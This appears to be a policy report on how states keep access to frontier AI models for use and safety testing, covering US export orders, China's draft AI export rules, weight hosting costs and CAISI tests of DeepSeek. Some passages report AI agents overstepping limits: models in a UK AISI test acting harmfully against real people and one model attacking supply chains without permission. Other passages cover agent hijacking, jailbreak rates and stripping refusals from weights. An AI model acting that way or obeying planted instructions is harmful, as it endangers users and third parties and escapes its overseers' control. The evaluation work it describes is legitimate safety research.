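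The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology with military uses mostly through published rules. It can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the 12 June letter as one of these. The letter's text was not public until Bloomberg printed it four days later, so until then foreign governments had to work from Anthropic's summary.

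A "deemed export" occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing crosses a border. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there.

A foreign government's AI institute fits that definition, and so do most of its staff. Suppose Singapore wanted to test Fable 5 while the order was in force:

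- If its testers used the API from Singapore, Commerce would treat their access as an export.
- If they flew to San Francisco and worked in Anthropic's office, it would be a deemed export.
- If Singapore hired an American testing company instead, the company's foreign engineers would still need a licence.
- If Anthropic had already hosted the model in a Singaporean data centre, the order would have applied there too, because it also covered transfers within a country.

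The last case matters for Anthropic's plan to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore. Local hosting can keep data in the country, but an order like this one could still apply to the model. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and the licence requirement as Lutnick wrote it had no exemption for that work either.

It is doubtful that using a model online counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks it now. The law firm also notes that the military-intelligence rule Lutnick relied on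 concerns specific countries, and that nobody had used it before to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

Commerce could reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a user can distil a model by training another on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because a patient engineer can also recover source code from ordinary machine-readable software, yet the regulations explicitly exclude such software from deemed exports. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, but that did not settle the legal question.

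The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary API use, but that argument helps serious evaluators less because it depends on the user never seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review concedes that access to weights probably is a release of technology. Testers who ask for white-box access are therefore asking for the kind of access that American export law covers most clearly. Before the partial release, Commerce assessed "diversion risks", meaning the chance that a model would reach the wrong hands. A government that also buys from Chinese AI companies can expect harder questions about those risks than Britain can.

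### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section establishing the scheme authorises mandatory licensing.

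A foreign institute can't see the threshold, so it can't predict which models the scheme will delay. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the arrangement as an exclusive preview for the US government. A foreign institute could still become a trusted partner, since the order doesn't prevent it. But under the order, early access is meant for secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, and there is no provision for foreign evaluators.

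The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An American company negotiating with a foreign institute at that point would have been unwise to promise it any access to a model before release.

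The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed how the voluntary approach worked in practice. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the model to a few government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked a company in advance to restrict a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on 26 June and gave officials the names of its roughly 20 partners. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal procedure, saying it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, "global partners" and others. CAISI tested the model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and the model went on general release on 9 July.

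Critics on the right and left called this licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the executive order as a de facto preapproval regime. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also written by Conner, argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone, because the government sets the standard, decides who gets early access, and influences the release date. A White House official rejected this, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that timing and scope were entirely up to the companies.

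The official is right about the text of the order, but the sequence of events supports the critics. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Anthropic received an export order, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to what the government asked of it. A request has much of the force of a licence condition when the company has just seen what refusal can lead to.

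A public licensing law might be an improvement for a hedging state, because it would normally include published criteria, deadlines and some form of appeal, which a foreign government could plan around. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could at least publish a control that names the technical features it is worried about. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress object to the secrecy and the lack of a legal process, though neither denies that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous release. Foreign users have more cause to object than Americans, since they can't vote for the Congress that would fix these problems.

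### Responses in Singapore and Seoul

On the afternoon of 12 June, hours before Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, Singapore announced an agreement meant to improve its access to frontier models. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) reports that IMDA, the digital regulator, and Microsoft signed a memorandum to explore how Singapore could get them for safety and security testing. They would also develop tests together, including some for how safely models operate in different languages. Worry about Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, prompted the agreement.

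Microsoft is a useful partner for evaluation methods, and a good test in Malay or Tamil can be run on any supplier's model. But the partnership offers little protection against an American order. Anthropic sells its models through Microsoft's cloud, among other channels, and had to reconnect that channel after the controls ended. Agreements with three American companies make a state safer if one of them goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but all three have to obey an order from Washington.

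In parliament on 7 July, Kenneth Tiong asked whether Singapore needed continued access to frontier AI, how the government would secure it against further restrictions, and how large a lag behind the frontier would be acceptable. MDDI, the digital ministry, answered that frontier models help with advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses are a small share of demand and capable models already exist for most other work. It said export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access "for the foreseeable future", so Singapore should be realistic and make the most of what it could get. MDDI gave no figure for the acceptable lag.

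This is a sensible policy for using AI, because most office work doesn't need the newest model. Testing is different, because one model's results don't carry over to another. If a ministry loses Fable 5 and switches to another supplier's model, it needs safety results for the replacement, preferably from tests done before it lost access. Singapore also has reason to study models it may never be allowed to use, since criminals may get hold of them or equally capable ones.

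Diversification therefore works only if the state has tested the alternatives and knows which models its software calls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for tools, such as sales software or coding assistants, that send requests to a restricted model in the background. Software that automatically switches to the newest version is especially vulnerable. A government tool set up that way could have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June and stopped working on 12 June.

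National AI institutes had the same worries when they met in Seoul that month. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's institute, told Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, that the American restrictions had unsettled them. Delegates wanted access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar action again. This request for a warning and some evidence, not a veto, is modest, but it still conflicts with the is-informed letter, which is confidential and can take effect on arrival. Kim also feared that tighter controls by both the United States and China would leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

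Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers went further, calling Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure AI of its own. Most hedging states can't realistically do that in the near term, so they have to negotiate.

### What developers grant foreign institutes

The US government gets the best access terms. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI as well as older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). After the June order, Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside the evaluators, significant computing power, and advance copies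 of its threat reports.

Among foreign institutes, Britain's has come closest to this. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* records that in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described working voluntarily with the British and American institutes, and that the British side spoke of "deep system access". In April 2026 UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated company networks with a budget of 100 million tokens, and found that it could take over a small, weakly defended one.

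Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations did get it, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports concern in Whitehall and at the institute, and British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received the older Mythos 5 that same month, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

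Anthropic gave no reason for the refusal. Possible explanations include protectionism, pressure from the unpublished US framework, and security concerns. On 28 July, UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test that gave models open internet access and disabled some of their filters. It had run the same challenge 122 times across several models, and some of the agents had carried out potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of finding it. According to ITPro, Mythos 5 was among the models involved. A developer could reasonably hesitate after such an incident, but there is no evidence that this was Anthropic's reason, and one refusal is not enough to establish a policy.

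OpenAI did not do the same. The Cabinet Office said in September that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Later that month UK AISI reported that in simulations the model attacked software supply chains without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The safeguards were off, which let the institute measure the models' full capability, but it disclosed that a setup error had also given them extra access at the start.

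| Evaluator | Model or agreement | Access before release | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Agreements with five American developers | Yes | Often stripped back |
| UK AISI | Anthropic's Fable 5 | Yes | On, since these were what it tested |
| UK AISI | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | Reportedly refused | No access |
| UK AISI | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Off in the tests published in December |
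| ENISA | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | No, about three months after launch | Fewer than Fable 5 |
| Singapore | Anthropic memorandum, October 2026 | No priority access | No published terms |

Britain is a close American ally with one of the world's best-staffed institutes, yet its access varied by developer and by model. Singapore, India or the UAE should expect at least as much variation, which is a good reason to put the terms of access in writing.

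### Terms of an evaluation agreement

Access before release is useful because the developer can still fix what the testers find, but developers can easily withhold it, as Mythos 5.1 showed. A state that mainly wants to check what its ministries will use can settle for access on release day if the ministries wait for the results. The agreement should then set a minimum testing period, and the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice would be a reasonable opening demand.

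A product name does not define the version precisely enough. Fable 5 had a different classifier on 1 July than on 9 June, so a safeguard test from launch week was out of date within a month. When Fable's classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8 to answer. The user gets a notice, but an automated test that ignores the notice will mix two models' answers into one score. An agreement should identify both the model and its filters, require notification when either changes, and require that the tested version stay available long enough for someone to repeat the tests.

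A state should ask for a version with safeguards off as well as the one it will deploy, since testers can learn little from Fable's refusals about the underlying model it shares with Mythos. This is probably the hardest term to win, and a hedging state may not be able to get it for the strongest models. The next best term is a right to detailed results from an institute that did get this access, including its prompts, budget and number of attempts. CAISI's verdict on Fable, as Anthropic relayed it, would fall well short of that.

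Publication terms must also cover dangerous findings. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so if Singapore's testers report one to Anthropic, the news may reach Washington. A report of this kind led to the June order. The testers could therefore lose access to the model by reporting a flaw in it. The agreement should specify who learns of a flaw, in what order, and how the parties will judge its severity.

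Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that could help with the last point. It scores a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things, but the US government could still disagree.

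Since launch, Anthropic has required customers of Fable to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, but MDDI expects suppliers not to retain government data at all. Evaluators could avoid part of this conflict by using invented citizens in their test prompts, though a developer that stored the prompts could still train on them. A state should ask for an exemption from retention, or at least a ban on training with its test data. The developer will want proof that the state can contain a model with its safeguards off. After the July incident, that means limiting internet access during tests and accepting a duty to report accidents promptly.

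No contract can oblige a company to defy an export order, but it can require the developer to tell the institute about the order at once. It can also allow the institute to keep its records, publish what it has already found, and continue testing older models the order doesn't cover. Finally, it can commit the developer to apply for a licence on the institute's behalf. Lutnick's first letter required such applications, and his second showed that Commerce was willing to exempt named organisations along with their foreign staff.

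Those organisations were American, however, so a hedging state would need to ask Washington directly, and in advance, to include its institute on any future list. Even then its place would be insecure, because Lutnick could change the list whenever he liked. The state's testers should also keep a complete set of tests ready to run on a replacement model. The obvious candidate is a Chinese model whose weights they have already downloaded, since neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a copy on the state's own machines.

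## China's draft export rules of October 2026 and the availability of weights

A state's downloaded copy of a model will eventually become outdated, and China's government is deciding how freely developers may release the models that would replace it. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models. The controls are still a draft, but the announcement also requires companies to register certain exports in advance, and that requirement took effect immediately.

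### The summer consultations

Officials had been discussing foreign access to Chinese models since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

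OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises an account from people involved in the talks. They said regulators wanted to keep the West from acquiring advanced Chinese technology and promising start-ups. The regulators asked the companies about limiting foreign downloads of weights and transfers of training data, while still letting overseas customers use the models as a service. In July, Reuters described a broader possible restriction on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Its later report, carried in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), confirms that the October draft does not restrict online services.

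The companies had reason to object to limits on downloads. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls, and notes that downloadable weights had helped Chinese models spread abroad. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, also thinks many Chinese developers keep their models open to gain users.

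### What the draft would control

China has had a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports since 2001. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) explains that companies can't export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The new draft would add 40 technologies, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Besides AI, it covers solar power and biomedicine.

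The prohibited AI entries mostly concern sensitive state uses. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. A hedging state would rarely want either. Another prohibited entry covers AI that generates and mutates malicious code. AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would be restricted rather than prohibited.

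The general-purpose models a ministry might use are more likely to fall under the restricted entry for large models. Its reported thresholds are 10²⁶ operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a top global ranking. The body of the announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) does not include these figures and refers readers to an annex for the technical scope. The Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson said only that most entries have specific technical limits. The Chinese ministries could change the figures before they issue the final catalogue.

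Current Chinese models already fall on both sides of the proposed parameter limit. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reports in *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and calls it the world's largest open model. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to *从1.6万亿到5万亿*, a self-published comparison of model sizes on the Chinese finance site Eastmoney (东方财富网).

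A model can exceed the parameter limit and stay well under the compute limit. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time, and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a tenth of 10²⁶. For models built this way, the parameter count is probably the limit that matters.

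The ranking test would be the hardest to plan around. A model's rank depends on what its competitors release, so its export status could change even if the model did not. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model in the week of 16 to 22 November, at 22nd overall. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), which reports the list, warns that the ranking measures users' preferences, not ability. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came 18th on Arena's separate list for agents. If the rule required a place in the overall top ten, no Chinese model would have met it that week.

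### Open releases and online services

The ministry would treat a model differently depending on how it reaches a foreign user. The exemption for technology already in the public domain is in the announcement. The other rules in the table come from the spokesperson's answers to reporters, which CCTV News (央视新闻) published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
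|---|---|
| Its weights are already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer releases new weights openly | Automatic licence or similar simplified procedure |
| A foreign customer installs it on local servers | Export licence |
| The developer runs it in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Users reach it through an API, website or app | Outside the controls on large models |
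| Users run a lightweight version on their own devices | Outside the controls on large models |

The spokesperson said the simplified procedure would let companies export open releases essentially as soon as they had filed. Developers would still need a licence, however, and the government could later make it harder to get. The exemption for public weights is more secure because the ministries wrote it into the announcement, and because files that thousands of people have copied would be very hard to recall.

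The spokesperson's answers do not make clear whether the cyber entries cover general-purpose models that can find software vulnerabilities, as Kimi K2.7 did when Anthropic gave it the tasks from Amazon's report. If the final catalogue treats such a model as vulnerability-discovery technology, the model would be restricted at any size. If it treats the model as a malicious-code generator, the developer couldn't release it abroad. Foreign evaluators could then lose access to the weights of the models whose cyber capabilities they most need to test.

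### The registration duty

Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register before they export a technology on the draft list. This includes exports they had started but not finished by that date. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by notifying the company. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

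The company decides whether its technology is on the list. It then reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. The announcement contains no approval step, so on paper the company has to give notice but does not need a licence.

Suppose Alibaba agreed to give Singapore's AI Safety Institute the weights of an unreleased model for testing. If the model met the thresholds, Alibaba would probably have to register the transfer as a licence for use abroad, naming the institute and the purpose. Beijing would therefore know about the evaluation before it began. A state can download public weights without giving Beijing this notice.

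On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration. The registrations covered releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual".

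The word "clear" in that headline is a little strong, since the companies had registered under a temporary scheme and the permanent controls did not yet exist. Even so, two developers got through the process within six days, which is encouraging, and the government chose to publicize it.

The comment period closed on 15 November. By early December there was no public sign of a final catalogue, so the registration duty remained in force. The two previous revisions took between six months and a year. *因时而变*, written for the law firm Han Kun by Duan, Lu and colleagues (2024), recounts that the ministry published one draft in late 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023. The final version narrowed or clarified several entries on new technologies after comments from industry. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*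 dates a later draft to 2 January 2025. That draft became final in July 2025. At a similar pace, the new catalogue would become final between spring and autumn 2027, though the ministries may move faster on AI.

### Will the rules curb open releases?

Chinese officials and state media say the draft rules won't make weights unavailable. The ministry's spokesperson said that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the policy was to encourage open source. Cui Fan, a trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the catalogue helps prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. In defending the controls, Cui also concedes that they are meant to keep some advanced technology in China.

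In July, before the draft existed, Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but it advised readers to stop taking every future release for granted. The evidence since then, including the two registrations, is mostly reassuring. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download days after the announcement.

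These cases don't show how the ministry would handle a much stronger model. The first open release above the final thresholds after the catalogue takes effect will be a better test. If the developer publishes the weights on the day it announces the model, the licence is probably as automatic as the ministry says. A delay of several months, or the release of only a smaller version, would suggest that it isn't.

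Developers may also stop releasing weights for their own reasons. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model private in November, and no public evidence links that decision to the draft rules. A company with an established user base has less to gain from releasing the weights of its best model. A hedging state loses access to the weights whether the company or the ministry is responsible, but relaxing the rules could restore access only if the rules were the reason for withholding them.

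### What evaluators gain from holding weights

The main benefit of having the weights is that the model stays the same. A tester can compute a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one number, and publish it with the results. Another institute can then check that it has the same model before repeating the test. To repeat the test exactly, it also needs the same software, instructions and sampling settings, and even then small numerical differences between machines can change some answers.

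A fixed copy also lets a state run improved tests on an older model. If the state writes a better set of Tamil medical questions in 2028, it can run them on the model its hospitals installed in 2026. The provider of a hosted model may have retired the version the state wants to test.

Evaluators who hold a model's weights can examine its activations without the developer's permission. They can also make a version without safeguards by training away its refusals. The developer never sees the test questions, so it can't prepare its next model for them. Evaluators can also search for backdoors, though the search may miss some that exist.

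Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes that open weights can come without the full training data. An evaluator who downloads such weights reaches only the fourth of the five levels of access.

A state should save a copy of each important model soon after its release, even if it has no immediate plan to test the model. Two trillion parameters at one byte each take up 2,000 gigabytes and fit on a few ordinary hard drives. The archive should also include the tokeniser, which breaks text into the units the model reads, along with the template for formatting conversations, the software that runs the model, and the licence as it stood that day. Without the right template, a good model can perform badly for reasons unrelated to its training.

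### Licences

Many Chinese developers use permissive licences. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including modification and sale. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models that year under Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive and also grants patent rights.

Some releases have licence conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model than K3, requires a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or US$20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. That wouldn't affect a government laboratory, but it might affect a contractor. DeepSeek's original licence for V3 barred military use and put disputes under Chinese law, so a defence ministry would have needed legal advice before testing the model. DeepSeek later moved to the MIT licence.

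Lawyers need to check the licence for each version, since a developer can change it from one release to the next. A developer generally can't withdraw an MIT or Apache licence from people who already hold a copy and follow its terms, but it can attach stricter terms to its next model or not release the weights.

### The cost of hosting

The weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes. For a model with two trillion parameters stored at one byte each:

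2,000 ÷ 141 = 14.2, so the weights alone need 15 accelerators

Manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight, so in practice the state needs two servers. Their sixteen chips hold 2,256 gigabytes, which leaves 256 gigabytes for the text the model is processing and its intermediate calculations. Long documents and many simultaneous users can fill that space quickly.

The number of bytes per parameter matters as much as the number of parameters:

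| Model size | Bytes per parameter | Weights | Accelerators for weights | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 1 | 1,600 GB | 12 | 2 |
| 2 trillion | 0.5 | 1,000 GB | 8 | 1 |
| 2 trillion | 1 | 2,000 GB | 15 | 2 |
| 2 trillion | 2 | 4,000 GB | 29 | 4 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1 | 2,800 GB | 20 | 3 |

Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the hardware needed, but it rounds the parameters and may change the model's behaviour. A ministry that uses a compressed version therefore needs test results for that version. Otherwise, a laboratory could test the full model on two servers and find no problems, and the ministry could then deploy a compressed copy that refuses harmful requests less reliably in Malay.

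Most governments can afford to rent accelerators. At an assumed US$3 per accelerator per hour, 16 accelerators cost US$48 an hour. Four weeks of continuous use, which is about as long as the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice, would cost roughly US$32,000, and a full year about US$420,000. Five specialists at an assumed US$150,000 each would cost US$750,000 a year, so the staff could cost more than the accelerators.

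The time needed depends on the test. If the two servers together generate 1,000 tokens a second, running a set of 5,300 questions eight times, with 2,000 tokens per answer, takes about 24 hours. At the same speed, a single attempt at a simulated cyberattack with UK AISI's budget of 100 million tokens could take about 28 hours, though it may be faster because the model reads text faster than it writes it. A fair estimate of the model's ability needs many attempts.

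Some white-box work needs much more hardware. Training every parameter with a standard method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 32,000 gigabytes for this model, which would require 29 servers. Testers can usually avoid this by training a small set of additional parameters and leaving the original weights fixed. This is enough for many attempts to remove refusals, but a failed attempt is only limited evidence that full retraining would also fail.

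The staff need to know how to spread one model across many chips, keep the system isolated from the internet, and recognise when faulty software has caused a bad result. People with these skills are scarce and can earn more at an AI company. Since the weights are the same for everyone, smaller states might share a laboratory and write their own tests in their own languages.

The H200 is an American product, so a state that needs more accelerators to run a Chinese model may have to accept conditions from the US government, as G42 did.

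### Hosted Chinese services

A state could avoid these costs by using the developer's own service. The draft leaves this option open, and it may become the only way to use the strongest Chinese models. The evaluator would then have only an ordinary customer's access, unless the developer agreed to provide more.

Data location is the most familiar concern. Under its 2025 privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' personal data, including their prompts, on servers in China, where the law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Alibaba Cloud has offered an international service that stores data in Singapore, which is better for a Singaporean agency, but the company still answers to the Chinese government. American providers must also obey legal demands from the US government, so a state that uses both countries' models should keep sensitive test data away from both sets of providers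 where it can.

Hosted models can also change under the same name. In 2025 DeepSeek moved the API name "deepseek-chat" from its V3 model to V3.1 and then to V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek announced these changes, but software using that name switched automatically. An agency that didn't read the announcements would have been relying on test results for a model it no longer used.

The hosted model may behave differently from the released one even when both come from the same weights. The provider can add filters, hidden instructions or a search tool, or run a compressed version to save money. In early 2025, users saw DeepSeek's app begin answering sensitive questions about Chinese politics and then delete the answer. A local copy lacks that filter but keeps any slant in the weights, so a test for political slant needs to cover both the hosted model and a local copy.

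The same weights can also behave differently depending on which company runs them. Moonshot published a checking tool in 2025 after it noticed that Kimi K2 used software tools less reliably on some companies' servers than on Moonshot's own. American cloud companies also host Chinese open-weight models. An agency that uses one of these companies keeps its prompts out of China, but the service is again exposed to an American order, and the agency still has to test that company's version.

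A state with its own copy can use it to check the hosted service. It sends the same 1,000 questions to both at regular intervals and compares the scores. If the local copy refuses 87 per cent of harmful requests and the service refuses 83 per cent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 1,000 + 0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The four-point gap is 2.5 times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. A two-point gap could easily be chance, although comparing the answers question by question would give a more precise result. The method shows a difference but not whether a filter, an update or a compressed model caused it. The method stops working when the provider no longer releases the weights of the version it hosts.

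For these reasons a government has to know which ministry uses which version and who runs it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), urges policymakers in general to base decisions on a detailed understanding of how people deploy these models. A register of deployments would be a cheap way for a hedging state to start.

### How the two governments' controls differ

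China's draft would restrict the transfer of weights without interrupting existing services, whereas the US order of June 2026 interrupted a service that people were using. The Chinese ministries also published the draft in advance and invited comments, so foreign governments have had more time to prepare.

The American action disrupted ordinary ministries more, but the Chinese draft could do more lasting damage to evaluators' work because it affects access to model weights, which allows the most thorough tests. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best weights abroad, a state that uses both countries' models would have to negotiate with companies in both for anything beyond an ordinary account.

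These positions partly reflect how the two industries distribute their models, and either government could change course. Washington has had little need to restrict downloads of closed models, though its export law probably covers weights too. Over the summer, Chinese officials reportedly considered limiting overseas access. The exemption for services comes from a spokesperson's answers about a draft, so a state shouldn't treat it as permanent.

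The spokesperson listed several kinds of export that would qualify for automatic licences or similar treatment, including joint research that uses overseas resources and work on international standards. The list did not include safety evaluation by a foreign government. A hedging state could ask the ministry to add it, and could promise to keep the weights secure and use them only for testing.

The spokesperson also promised more help for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in 2025. Membership might make it easier to get Chinese weights. But American officials already worry about where their own models end up, and they could be less willing to grant requests from a state that joined for this reason.

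## Government and independent tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so foreign governments can test them without asking permission. The American government's CAISI released five reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. It worked with UK AISI on the Kimi K3 report. A state that deploys both American and Chinese models can read all five for free, but CAISI chose the models, settings and questions to suit American needs, which affects how far the results apply elsewhere.

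### CAISI's test of DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies.

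The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in cybersecurity and software engineering, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. The two models performed similarly on general knowledge. In results CAISI published later, V3.1 scored 89.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, and the best American model scored 90.2.

The differences in security were much larger. In an agent hijacking test, an AI agent does an ordinary job, such as handling email, and some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow those instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

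A ratio like this is hard to use without the underlying rates. Twelve times the American rate is 12 per cent if American models are hijacked in 1 per cent of attempts, but 60 per cent if they are hijacked in 5 per cent. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates for one task in the full report. The older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models. A ministry that lets an agent read its incoming mail would have good reason to worry about R1's rate, and some reason to worry even at the American rate.

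CAISI also found that R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These figures don't show how often the models would comply without a jailbreak.

NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The difference looks less dramatic in percentages. For V3.1, Ticong gives rates of 5 per cent of answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own machines, so the slant it measured came from the model itself.

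### Political statements and criticism

The announcement opened with a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The cyber and software results support "far behind", but the knowledge results don't. CAISI compared one Chinese company with two American ones, so it had no evidence about foreign AI in general. American models are also foreign to a ministry in Singapore, and Lutnick cut off access to two of them nine months after the announcement.

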